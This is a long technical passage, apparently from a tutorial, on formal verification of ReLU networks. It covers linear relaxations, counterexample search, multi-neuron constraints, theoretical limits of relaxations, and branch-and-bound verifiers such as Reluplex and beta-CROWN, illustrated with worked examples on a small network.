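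The test adds only one forward pass to solving the linear program. BaBSR, the earlier verifier that solves a linear program for each case, evaluates the network at every solution this way, according to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*.

Bound propagation also gives a candidate counterexample, the corner that Li, Song and Li test. In the example, its lower bound on the margin is t - 2 - x1, which is smallest at x1 = 1. The coefficient of x2 is zero, in which case their rule picks the lower limit, x2 = -1. The margin at (1, -1) is again t - 2.

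In this network the candidate always lies where the true margin is smallest, so the test finds a violation whenever there is one. Other networks are less convenient. Take one input x between -1 and 1 and the margin

0.3 - ReLU(x) + 0.75·ReLU(x - 0.2)

The triangle for the first unit allows activations up to (x + 1)/2, so the linear program reaches its minimum of -0.3 at x = 0.2. A forward pass gives a margin of 0.1 there, so the candidate is spurious. But at x = 1 the margin is 0.3 - 1 + 0.6 = -0.1, which is a real violation. A spurious candidate is therefore not evidence that the property holds.

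The candidate does show where the relaxation is inaccurate. At x = 0.2 the program allows the first unit an activation of 0.6 instead of 0.2, and this error of 0.4 accounts for the whole difference between -0.3 and 0.1. Li, Song and Li use such errors to choose which unit to split. In their example, one unit's pre-activation ranges from -2 to 18 and another's from -4 to 4. The first has the wider range, but at the candidate its upper line is only 1 above the true activation, while the other unit's is 2 above it.

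### Searching for a counterexample by gradient descent

A verifier can also search for counterexamples without a relaxation. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an input in the region and uses backpropagation to calculate how the margin changes with each input value. It then moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the margin. If the step leaves the box, PGD projects the input back by moving each out-of-range value to its nearest limit. It repeats these steps, usually from many random starting points, and stops if the margin reaches zero or less.

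In the one-input network, PGD succeeds when it starts from the spurious candidate x = 0.2. The margin falls as x increases, so PGD moves right until it reaches the violation at x = 1. It fails when it starts from x = -0.5 because both units are inactive there and the slope of the margin is zero, so PGD never moves.

The two-input network has a similar flat part, a quarter of the square, on the left, where both hidden units are inactive and the slope is zero. With t = 1.5, a search that starts outside it, at (0.3, 0.1), finds that increasing x1 lowers the margin and moves to the edge x1 = 1, where the margin is -0.5. A random start falls in the flat part one time in four, but ten independent random starts would all fall there only about once in a million attempts, so restarts solve the problem for this network.

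In larger networks the search can also stop in a local minimum, where every small step raises the margin but a distant input has a lower one. The region may still contain a counterexample no matter how many restarts fail. Zhou and colleagues planted errors that strong attacks missed. They made these errors hard to find partly by aiming for violations of no more than 0.01, because attacks found larger ones more easily.

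They also ran four verifiers on these networks, with 100 seconds for each problem. The verifiers, too, missed most of the planted errors. On the four networks with two convolutional layers, no verifier found any of the 34.

### Enclosing the minimum from two sides

Every forward pass on an input in the region gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, because the minimum can't be higher than the margin at that input. The linear program gives a lower bound. Together they enclose the true minimum, and the verdict depends on where zero lies:

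| t | Lower bound from the linear program | Upper bound from a forward pass at (1, 0) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | proved |
| 2.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 1.5 | -1.5 | -0.5 | disproved |

In all three rows the upper bound equals the true minimum, t - 2, and the lower bound is too low by 1. With t = 2.5, only a better lower bound can decide the case, because further searching can't find an input with a lower margin than (1, 0). But the verifier can't determine this from the two bounds alone, since they don't show which of them is inaccurate.

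*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that any feasible point gives a valid upper bound on the minimum margin, so heuristic methods are enough to find one. The verifier keeps the lowest value it has found and can stop as soon as that value falls below zero. A point with a margin of -0.1 disproves the property even if the exact minimum is -0.5.

### E-Globe

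A recent method tries to bring the upper bound as close to the minimum as possible. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, replace the triangle with an exact description of the ReLU. Each unstable unit gets two variables, p and q, with these constraints:

z = p - q

h = p

p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and p·q = 0

The product is zero only if p or q is zero. If the pre-activation z is 1, then p = 1 and q = 0, and if z is -2, then p = 0 and q = 2. The activation h therefore always equals ReLU(z). In the example network, the linear program allowed z = 1 with h = 1.5. That would require p = 1.5 and q = 0.5, whose product is 0.75, so the new constraints exclude it.

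The product makes the problem non-linear, so a solver may stop at a local minimum, which is the danger Thrun saw in non-linear optimisation. E-Globe avoids this danger by using the result only as an upper bound on the minimum margin. The bound is valid because every feasible point corresponds to a real input, whose margin can't be below the true minimum.

E-Globe allows p·q to exceed 0, up to a limit between 10^-8 and 10^-5, because this helps the solver. With the looser limit, a unit whose pre-activation is 0 could have an activation of about 0.003. Li, Kazi and colleagues report that the effect on the bound is below 10^-5, but a forward pass should still confirm any violation.

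E-Globe found tighter upper bounds than PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 problems, for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. When each input value could change by up to 0.03, E-Globe's bounds were on average 0.003 above the true minimum, and PGD's were 0.204 above it. For changes of up to 0.01, the gaps were 0.0005 and 0.17. PGD was much faster, at about 0.002 seconds per problem, while E-Globe took up to 30 seconds on problems with fewer than about 180 unstable units.

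The paper also reports that PGD produced an upper bound in only 42% of the problems with the larger change and 21% of those with the smaller one, while E-Globe produced one in every problem. This comparison is unfair to PGD because it counts only the problems where PGD found a counterexample, although every input PGD visits gives a valid upper bound. The gaps are better evidence, and they matter most when a violation is shallow or someone wants to know the size of the minimum margin. For a deep violation, PGD's looser bound is also negative and gives the same verdict in far less time.

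E-Globe combines its upper bounds with lower bounds from β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles splits, and narrows the gap by splitting units. It stops when the signs settle the question or the gap is small enough. On one hard problem, the upper bound was close to the true minimum after a few rounds, and most of the later improvement came from raising the lower bound. The example network with t = 2.5 is in the same position. (Once a problem has been split, the lower bound for the whole region is the smallest one among the open cases. The pseudocode in the paper takes the largest, which isn't a valid bound.)

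### Checking a disproof and checking a proof

A counterexample is easy to check. For an ACAS Xu network, it consists of five numbers. Anyone with the network can confirm that they lie in the region and run one forward pass to see which class the network gives them. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the numbers or whether the verifier has bugs.

A proof has to account for every input. For a single linear program, a list of multipliers is enough. If the verifier has split the problem, each case needs its own list, so the proof grows with the number of cases, which may run into millions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) keeps these lists in a tree that follows the splits.

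Complexity theory describes the same asymmetry. Wurm shows that every false rule about a ReLU network has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The main part of this certificate is a list of which ReLUs are active at some counterexample. Fixing these states makes every ReLU linear, so a linear program can find an input that violates the rule. If every true rule also had a short certificate that could be checked quickly, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

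The rules of the verification competition reflect this difference. Ladner and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The organisers check it by running the network themselves, ignoring the output the tool reported. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Guessing after a failed proof would therefore raise a tool's score on average only if more than 93.75% of its guesses were right.

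A counterexample can also overturn a claimed proof. The 2025 competition included a set of problems based on the same idea as Zhou and colleagues' planted errors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every problem in the set has a counterexample, so a tool that reports a proof for any of them probably has a bug.

### Ties

With t = 2, the minimum margin of the example network is exactly 0, and (1, 0) is a counterexample because a tie counts as a violation. The network might still return class A there, since many programs choose the first tied class in the list. E-Globe, however, treats a minimum of zero as safe, so the same network would have the property under its definition.

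Counting ties as violations suits linear programming because a linear program's inequalities include their boundaries, so it can express "margin ≤ 0" directly but not "margin < 0". If the program with "margin ≤ 0" is infeasible, the margin is strictly positive everywhere. Thrun also counts ties as violations, since the output interval he assumes when testing a rule includes the threshold.

Whether ties are allowed also affects what a bound of exactly zero means. With t = 3, the linear program's minimum is 0, although the true minimum is 1. This bound proves the property if ties are allowed but leaves it undecided if they aren't.

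For networks with real-valued scores, rounding errors near zero matter more than exact ties. But ties are common in networks whose outputs can only be 0 or 1. Wurm notes that such a network with many outputs is very likely to give several of them the top score, so many verdicts can depend on how ties are treated.

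## How tight a linear relaxation can be

With t = 2.5, the example network stays undecided because the linear program's minimum margin is 1 below the true minimum. Closing this gap requires different constraints, not a better solver.

### Where the error comes from

At the input (1, 0), the linear program sets both activations to 1.5 instead of 1. In the triangle for h1, the point z1 = 1, h1 = 1.5 lies on the upper line and is the weighted average of the corners (-2, 0) and (2, 2), with weights 1/4 and 3/4. The network produces the first corner only at the input (-1, -1) and the second only at (1, 1). The average of these inputs with the same weights is (0.5, 0.5), not (1, 0).

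The same calculation for h2 gives the average input (0.5, -0.5). So the two units rely on different mixtures of inputs, and neither averages to (1, 0). The program accepts the combination anyway, because each triangle constrains only one unit's z and h.

A wider region makes this worse. For a box centred on (0.5, 0) that extends r in each direction, both units are always active up to r = 0.25, and the linear program is exact. Beyond that, the upper lines allow h1 + h2 to reach 0.75 + 3r, while the true maximum is 1 + 2r, so the error is r - 0.25.

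Errors in different units can also add up. Suppose the network has n pairs of hidden units, ReLU(x1 + yi) and ReLU(x1 - yi), with a separate input yi for each pair, and the margin subtracts all of them. Each pair's true sum is at most 2, but the program allows 3. It allows 3 for every pair at the same input, so the bound on the margin is too low by n.

Depth can loosen the relaxation because errors in earlier layers widen the ranges computed for later ones. Suppose the example network has another unit, g = ReLU(h1 + h2 - 2). Its pre-activation never exceeds 0, so g is always 0. But the linear program's upper bound on h1 + h2 is 3, so the pre-activation's computed range is -2 to 1, and the relaxation allows g to reach 1. If the next layer multiplies g by 4, the error becomes 4.

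### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues tested how much such errors matter on trained networks. They used 22 years of processor time to solve this kind of relaxation exactly and see whether solving it better could improve verification much.

The networks classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Some were fully connected, with one hidden layer of 500 units or two of 100, and others were convolutional. The team used ordinary training, training on adversarial examples found by PGD, or Wong and Kolter's method, which improves the provable bound itself.

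The main measure was the robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong either as they are or after some allowed change. An attack gives a lower bound on this share. A verifier gives an upper bound, by counting every image it can't prove. Salman and colleagues also ran a mixed-integer solver, which keeps the ReLUs exact, with a limit of one hour. These are results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units:

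| Training | Change per pixel | PGD attack (lower bound) | Mixed-integer solver | Linear program (upper bound) | Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
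| Wong and Kolter | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For at least 12.9% of the test images in the first row, the mixed-integer solver found a proof and the linear program did not. For the adversarially trained network, the figure is 27.2%. The first two rows concern the same network, and making the box 1.5 times as wide increased the gap between the attack and the linear program from about 16 to 45 percentage points.

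The team judged the linear program's improvement over the fixed slopes too small to close the gap. In the first row, the program removed 8.7 of the 21.6 points between the fixed slopes and the mixed-integer solver's upper limit, which is arguably not small, but it needed a computing cluster and most of the gap remained.

A second experiment used ten images from each collection. For each image, the team searched for the largest change per pixel that a verifier could prove harmless (the certified distance) and the smallest at which PGD found a counterexample (the attack distance). The attack distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, less than 1.5 times for MNIST networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method, and 1.5 to 2 times for all the CIFAR-10 networks. The true limit lies between the two distances, so these ratios overstate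 the relaxation's error wherever PGD missed a closer counterexample.

Salman and colleagues call the limit a convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that relaxes each activation function separately, but not to verification as a whole. Working with multipliers doesn't avoid it, because the best dual bound equals the primal minimum. They point out that the barrier may matter little for a network trained to suit the relaxation, as the fourth row of the table suggests.

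The barrier also assumes ranges that hold for every input in the region, so it doesn't limit Ehlers' procedure, whose ranges only have to hold for inputs that violate the property.

### Constraints on several units at once

A direct answer is to relax several units together. In 2019, *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, by Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, introduced k-ReLU, which jointly relaxes groups of k units in the same layer. Its worked example has the same first hidden layer as the network used here.

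The method first bounds sums and differences of the pre-activations in a group. Here z1 + z2 equals 2·x1 and z1 - z2 equals 2·x2, so both lie between -2 and 2. This confines the pair (z1, z2) to a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2), whereas separate ranges allow the whole square around it. Next, the method considers the four combinations of active and inactive units. Each combination makes both ReLUs linear, and the method computes the smallest convex set that contains all four pieces. This yields a new inequality:

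2·h1 + 2·h2 - z1 - z2 ≤ 2

The inequality holds because 2·ReLU(z) - z is the absolute value of z, and |z1| + |z2| is at most 2 in the diamond. The two triangles alone give a weaker bound, with 4 on the right-hand side. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the inequality becomes h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1, which is at most 2. This is the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 that removed all the error in the first linear program, and k-ReLU finds it automatically. The lower bound on the margin rises from t - 3 to the exact value t - 2, which decides the case t = 2.5.

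A group of k units has 2^k combinations, and computing the convex set can take time exponential in k. The team therefore computed it directly only for groups of two or three units and used the results to build constraints for larger groups. They grouped units with large triangles together, but in one test this proved only one more image than random grouping (35 instead of 34).

On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 units, the tool kPoly, which combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly, proved that 506 of 950 images keep their class under changes of up to 0.015. DeepPoly alone proved this for 259 images, but it took 0.9 seconds per image, compared with 464 for kPoly. Not all of this gain in proved images comes from the joint constraints, because kPoly also used linear programs and a mixed-integer encoding of the second layer. In a cleaner comparison on the first 100 images for a small convolutional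 network, kPoly proved 20 with triangles and 35 with joint constraints.

For the nine-layer network, groups of three also shrank the volume of the computed output box by nine orders of magnitude compared with triangles. The box has ten dimensions, one per digit, so each side became only about eight times shorter on average. Networks with some form of robust training gained less. On the largest of these, with more than 100,000 units, kPoly verified 245 images and DeepPoly 243.

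### A tighter relaxation of one unit

It is also possible to keep treating units one at a time and still improve on the triangle. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues relax the weighted sum and the ReLU together, so that the inequalities contain the unit's inputs instead of only their sum. For h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) in the example network, the upper limits become:

h1 ≤ 1 + x1

h1 ≤ 1 + x2

The triangle's upper line, h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2, is the average of the limits 1 + x1 and 1 + x2, so it is weaker than the smaller of them wherever x1 and x2 differ. For h2, the corresponding limits are 1 + x1 and 1 - x2. Adding h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 - x2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so this relaxation also removes the whole error, without a constraint containing both units. At the input (1, 0), it limits each activation to its true value of 1. The mixture behind each activation must now average to the right inputs, not only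 to the right pre-activation.

If the unit's inputs fill a box, this is the tightest possible relaxation of the unit. The triangle's upper limit can exceed the new one by an amount that grows at least linearly with the number of inputs. But the inputs to later layers are the activations of earlier units. These activations rarely vary independently, and the relaxation of a single unit ignores the dependencies between them.

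The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Listing them is unnecessary, though, because a short procedure finds the one that a given point violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. The team's method OptC2V solves the linear program with triangles, adds the most violated inequality for each unit and solves it again, for three rounds. FastC2V does something similar in bound propagation, replacing a unit's upper line with one of the new inequalities. These are the results on the same nine-layer network and images:

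| Method | Images proved | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 259 | 5.6 seconds |
| FastC2V | 392 | 57 seconds |
| Linear program with triangles | 307 | 2,825 seconds |
| OptC2V | 528 | 3,451 seconds |

FastC2V proved more images than the linear program with triangles in about a fiftieth of the time, and it did better on six of the seven networks tested. So choosing one good inequality per unit can prove more images than solving the weaker relaxation exactly. OptC2V proved more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks. Even so, on the nine-layer network, OptC2V could not prove 383 of the 911 images for which an attack found no counterexample.

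### Joint constraints for a few chosen units

Computing joint constraints throughout a network is slow, and most of them may contribute little. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only two or three units from one layer at a time. To choose the units, they adapt a rule that other verifiers use to decide which unit to split. The rule estimates how much the bounds on the network's output depend on each unit.

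The method fixes the left-hand side of each joint inequality in advance and then looks for the smallest valid constant on the right. In the example network, one candidate is h1 + h2 - (z1 + z2)/2 ≤ d, for which the triangles give d = 2. The method checks the four combinations of active and inactive units:

- If both units are active, the left-hand side equals x1.
- If only the first is active, it equals x2.
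- If only the second is active, it equals -x2.
- If neither is active, it equals -x1.

None of these can exceed 1, so d = 1 is valid. This is half of k-ReLU's inequality and gives the same exact bound. Two units require 4 such inequalities and three require 20.

Shmuel and Katz added this step to the verifier Marabou, before its first case split, and tested it on 344 problems about MNIST networks with various activation functions. Marabou solved 301 of them, up from 202 with only DeepPoly at that stage. The average time per solved problem fell from 751 to 619 seconds. A version that computed joint constraints for nearly all unstable units solved only 94 within the time limit of almost four hours.

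Of the 99 additional problems solved, 65 came from a single network with eight layers of 100 units. On another network, the version with constraints for nearly all units solved all 36 problems, while the selective one solved 29. The new step also uses linear programs that assume a violation, as Ehlers' procedure does. The version with DeepPoly alone has no such step, so some of the improvement may come from those programs instead of the joint constraints.

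### What interval arithmetic cannot prove

These experiments show how much particular relaxations lose on particular networks, but not whether someone could design or train a network on which a simple relaxation loses nothing. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that this is impossible for interval arithmetic, even for a tiny classification task.

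The task has one input, and the score should be positive at 0 and negative at -2 and 2. The intervals to be verified are all those that extend less than 1 in each direction from one of these points, so intervals around different points never meet. For any feedforward ReLU network, interval arithmetic fails to prove the correct sign on at least one of these intervals.

The function 1 - |x| has the correct sign on all these intervals, and a network can compute it as 1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x). For x between -r and r, interval arithmetic gives each ReLU an upper bound of r, so the score's lower bound is 1 - 2r, which is positive only if r is below 0.5. Other networks can do better, but none succeeds for every r below 1.

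This is because any network with the correct signs must score 0 at both -1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network gives two different inputs the same output, interval arithmetic computes a range containing that output for some interval strictly between them. So interval arithmetic can't rule out a score of 0 on some interval between -1 and 1, even though the true score is positive throughout that interval.

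Triangle relaxations give this network's exact lower limit, 1 - r, because their two upper lines, (x + r)/2 and (-x + r)/2, add up to r.

A second theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer. The points are now 2, 4, 6 and so on, the labels alternate between -1 and 1, and the network must output exactly the label at each point. For any α up to 1, if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, interval arithmetic cannot prove that the output has the correct sign within a distance α of every point. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough.

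Neither theorem rules out a close approximation by deeper networks. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier result that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any ε above 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box. So a suitable network exists for the three points and a fixed distance such as 0.99. The known constructions need wider networks as ε shrinks, which limits their practical value.

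### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

Baader and colleagues asked the same question about stronger relaxations. They call a relaxation's analysis of a network precise if, for every box of inputs, the lower and upper bounds it computes equal the true minimum and maximum of the output. A relaxation can express a class of functions if, for each function in the class, some finite ReLU network computes that function exactly and the relaxation analyzes that network precisely.

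The functions they considered are continuous and consist of linear pieces, as every ReLU network's output does. For functions of one input, they give these results:

| Relaxation | All monotonic functions | All convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangles | yes | yes | open |
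| All units of a layer together | yes | yes | yes |

With two inputs, even triangles do not give exact bounds for a simple function, the maximum of two numbers. One network computes max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x - y). When x and y lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives ReLU(x - y) ≤ (x - y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the output is then (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network for this function has a precise analysis with triangles either. They choose a point where x = y and a small neighbourhood around it in which every unit either never switches between active and inactive or switches exactly where x = y. They then reduce the network to the form above, whose analysis is not precise, without making the network's analysis less precise.

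Two forward passes give the exact range of this function over any box, because max(x, y) never decreases when x or y rises. So the difficulty comes from the relaxation, not the function. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' inequalities avoid this difficulty here because they include ReLU(x - y) ≤ 1 - y, which makes the upper bound exactly 1.

The impossibility result applies to exact bounds on every box, but a proof only needs a positive lower bound on the margin for one region.

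### Relaxing whole layers together

Even the tightest possible linear constraints on all the units of each layer together can give a loose bound. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that for any input region and any number T, there is a ReLU network for which the lower bound from these constraints is at least T below the true minimum.

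Mao and colleagues' example has two inputs between -1 and 1 and two units in the first hidden layer, like the network used throughout, but its weights are different. In the network used throughout, the possible pairs (h1, h2) fill a triangle, which linear constraints can describe exactly. In Mao and colleagues' network, they fill a smaller triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that continue along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any linear program that allows (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also allow their midpoint, (1, 1), which the network can't produce.

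The next layers compute |h1 - 1| + |h2 - 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair (h1, h2) the network produces. The relaxation also allows the pair (1, 1), where this sum is 0, so its lower bound is at most 0. The error is therefore at least 1, and scaling up the output weights makes it as large as desired.

Constraints that span several layers don't remove the limit. For any fixed fraction below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which even the tightest constraints covering that fraction of its layers, taken consecutively, fail. They insert layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two parts of the example are too far apart for one set of constraints to cover both. Constraints on the whole network at once would be exact, but finding them is as hard as the original problem. The team formalised all its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

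In these theorems, the network depends on the relaxation, so they don't imply that joint constraints fail on any particular trained network. Splitting the problem into cases can also remove the error. Another result shows that every ReLU network has an equivalent network for which the layer-by-layer relaxation gives the exact minimum and maximum. But the proof builds the equivalent network from the original's minimum and maximum, which are the numbers a verifier needs to compute.

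## Splitting the problem until every case is decided

With t = 2.5, the triangle relaxation gives the example network a lower bound of -0.5, and a forward pass at the candidate (1, 0) gives a margin of 0.5, so the question is still undecided. A tighter relaxation can decide it, but most verifiers instead split the problem into smaller cases, where the ordinary triangle relaxation is more accurate.

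### Branch and bound

Computer scientists call this method branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole input region, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a case from the list. If the list is empty, report that the property holds.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin in this case. If it is positive, drop the case and go back to step 1.
3. Run the network on a candidate input from this case. If the margin there is zero or negative, report a counterexample and stop.
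4. Otherwise, split the case in two and add both parts to the list.

The two parts must together contain every input of the case they replace. Then, if the list becomes empty, every input in the region belongs to some case with a positive lower bound.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes a version that looks for the minimum margin itself. It stops when the lowest margin found so far is within a chosen distance of the lower bound for the whole region. Several earlier verifiers are special cases of this procedure that differ in how they compute bounds, how they split, and which open case they take next.

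### Cutting the input box

The simplest split cuts the input box. In the example network with t = 2.5, suppose the verifier cuts the square at x1 = 0. In the left half, both pre-activations lie between -2 and 1, so the triangles are smaller and the lower bound on the margin rises from -0.5 to about 1.17. In the right half, the bound rises only to about -0.17, which is still negative. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, so three boxes complete the proof.

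The verifier has to choose the right input to split. If it splits at x2 = 0 first, both halves have a lower bound of about -0.17, so both remain undecided.

Input splitting works for any activation function, because a smaller box usually narrows the ranges in every layer. Each part is still a box, so the verifier can treat it like the original problem. But halving each of n inputs once produces 2^n boxes, which is manageable for an ACAS Xu network but not for a photograph. Cutting only a few inputs produces fewer boxes, but it hardly changes the bound when thousands of pixels each contribute a little to the margin.

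### Splitting a unit

The other kind of split considers an unstable unit's active and inactive states separately. The ReLU is linear in each state, so the unit no longer needs a triangle.

In the example, the verifier can split the first hidden unit, whose pre-activation is x1 + x2. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0. Since h2 is at most 2, the margin is at least 2.5 - 2 = 0.5, which proves this case.

If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2, but h2 is still bounded by its triangle, with the upper line (x1 - x2 + 2)/2. Adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1), so the lower bound on the margin is still -0.5. A forward pass at (1, 1) gives a margin of 0.5, so this candidate is spurious too. Recomputing the range of the second unit doesn't help, because x1 - x2 can still take every value from -2 to 2.

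The verifier therefore splits this case again, on x1 - x2. Now no triangles remain, and the proof is complete:

| Case | h1 | h2 | Margin is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | at most 2 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 - x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 - x2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 | x1 - x2 | 0.5 |

The same three cases prove the property for every t above 2, because the lower bound in each case is t - 2. Halving x1 repeatedly takes more boxes as t approaches 2, and at t = 2.01 it takes nine.

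Unit splitting suits images because the number of possible splits depends on the number of unstable units, not the number of pixels, and a small change to an image often leaves most units stable. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports that splitting on ReLUs works well on convolutional networks with many inputs, where earlier methods often failed. Li, Song and Li tested their splitting rule only on image networks because they considered cutting the inputs effective for problems like ACAS Xu but intractable for images. According to the tool descriptions Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition, PyRAT cuts the inputs on smaller problems and splits units on larger ReLU networks, while CORA does both at once.

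### Why unit splitting always ends

Suppose a network has n unstable units. After at most n splits along any path, every unit in the case is active or inactive, and the network is linear there. The linear program then contains no triangles, so its minimum is the true minimum margin for that case. There are three possible outcomes:

- The minimum is positive, which proves the case.
- The minimum is zero or negative, and the input that attains it is a real counterexample.
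- The program is infeasible, which means that the case contains no inputs.

There are at most 2^n cases, and each ends in one of these ways, so the verifier always proves or disproves the claim if it has enough time. A verifier with this property is called complete. The argument depends on the ReLU consisting of two straight pieces, so it doesn't apply to a sigmoid, which stays curved however often the verifier splits its range.

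An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so splitting all of them could produce up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. In practice a verifier stops far earlier on most paths, as it did in the example when x1 + x2 ≤ 0. One split can also settle other units, because it narrows their ranges. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units in an ACAS Xu network often settled all the rest.

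### One 0/1 variable per unstable unit

The 0/1 variables of a mixed-integer program express the same choice between cases. For an unstable unit with a pre-activation between l and u, a standard encoding adds a variable d and these constraints:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·d

h ≤ z - l·(1 - d)

If d = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, so the unit is active. If d = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the unit is inactive. The program therefore describes the network exactly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) uses this approach for verification.

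If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow exactly the points in the triangle. (Multiplying the third constraint by -l/(u - l) and the fourth by u/(u - l) and adding them removes d and leaves the triangle's upper line.) In the example network, the relaxed solution at (1, 0) with both activations at 1.5 has d = 0.75 for each unit. Since d must be 0 or 1, a mixed-integer solver tries each value separately, which is the same as splitting the unit. General-purpose solvers thus also use branch and bound, along with many other techniques that aren't specific to neural networks.

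### Reluplex

Splitting every unit in advance would be impractical for large networks, so Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, postpones each split as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, which can let variables go outside their limits and correct them later. Reluplex treats ReLUs the same way, giving each unit separate variables for its pre-activation and activation, which may temporarily violate the ReLU relation.

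Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), where x lies between 0 and 1. The task is to find an input that gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and makes these repairs:

1. It raises the output to 0.5, as the task requires.
2. It raises the activation of the first unit to 0.5, so that the activations add up to the output.
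3. It raises that unit's pre-activation from 0 to 0.5, because the ReLU of 0 is not 0.5.
4. It sets x to 0.5 to match.
5. It sets the second unit's pre-activation to -0.5, whose ReLU is 0.

All the values are now consistent, and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex didn't have to split either unit. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times, a number the team chose by experiment.

Reluplex solved all eight problems in a test on two ACAS Xu networks, where every problem was simple and had a solution. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three. It was fast when it could avoid splitting but never finished when it had to split. Four general-purpose logic solvers solved at most two each. To prove the "strong right" property, Reluplex needed 58,914 splits, nested up to 46 deep, which is far fewer than 2^300.

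Reluplex also looks for the split that caused a contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the last three together instead of working through their alternatives.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reuse such findings in later questions about the same network. In the example, the proof for t = 2.5 shows that no violation is possible while the first unit is inactive. With t = 3, a violation would require h1 + h2 to be even larger, so the finding still holds and the verifier can skip that case. The finding also holds for a smaller box. Adding this method to Marabou made it up to 1.9 times as fast on tasks that ask many related questions, such as searching for the largest box with a single class.

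### Split constraints without an LP solver

A linear program can include a split directly, because a constraint such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 is another linear inequality. Plain bound propagation can't enforce such constraints, so Xu and colleagues still needed an LP solver. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed that need by giving each split constraint its own multiplier, β.

Suppose both hidden units of the example network are inactive, so x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 - x2 ≤ 0, and a different output layer gives the linear bound 0.5 - x1 on the margin. Over the whole box, this bound can be as low as -0.5. Adding the two constraints gives x1 ≤ 0, so in this case the bound is at least 0.5.

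To use the constraints, β-CROWN adds them to the bound with multipliers of zero or more:

0.5 - x1 + β1·(x1 + x2) + β2·(x1 - x2)

Both added terms are zero or negative within the case, so the sum is still a valid lower bound there. Its minimum over the box is:

0.5 - |β1 + β2 - 1| - |β1 - β2|

With both multipliers at 0, the bound is -0.5, the same as before. With both at 0.3 it is 0.1, which proves the case, and with both at 0.5 it is 0.5. β-CROWN raises the bound by gradient steps and can stop as soon as the bound is positive. In a deeper network, it adds the corresponding terms at each layer on the way back to the input.

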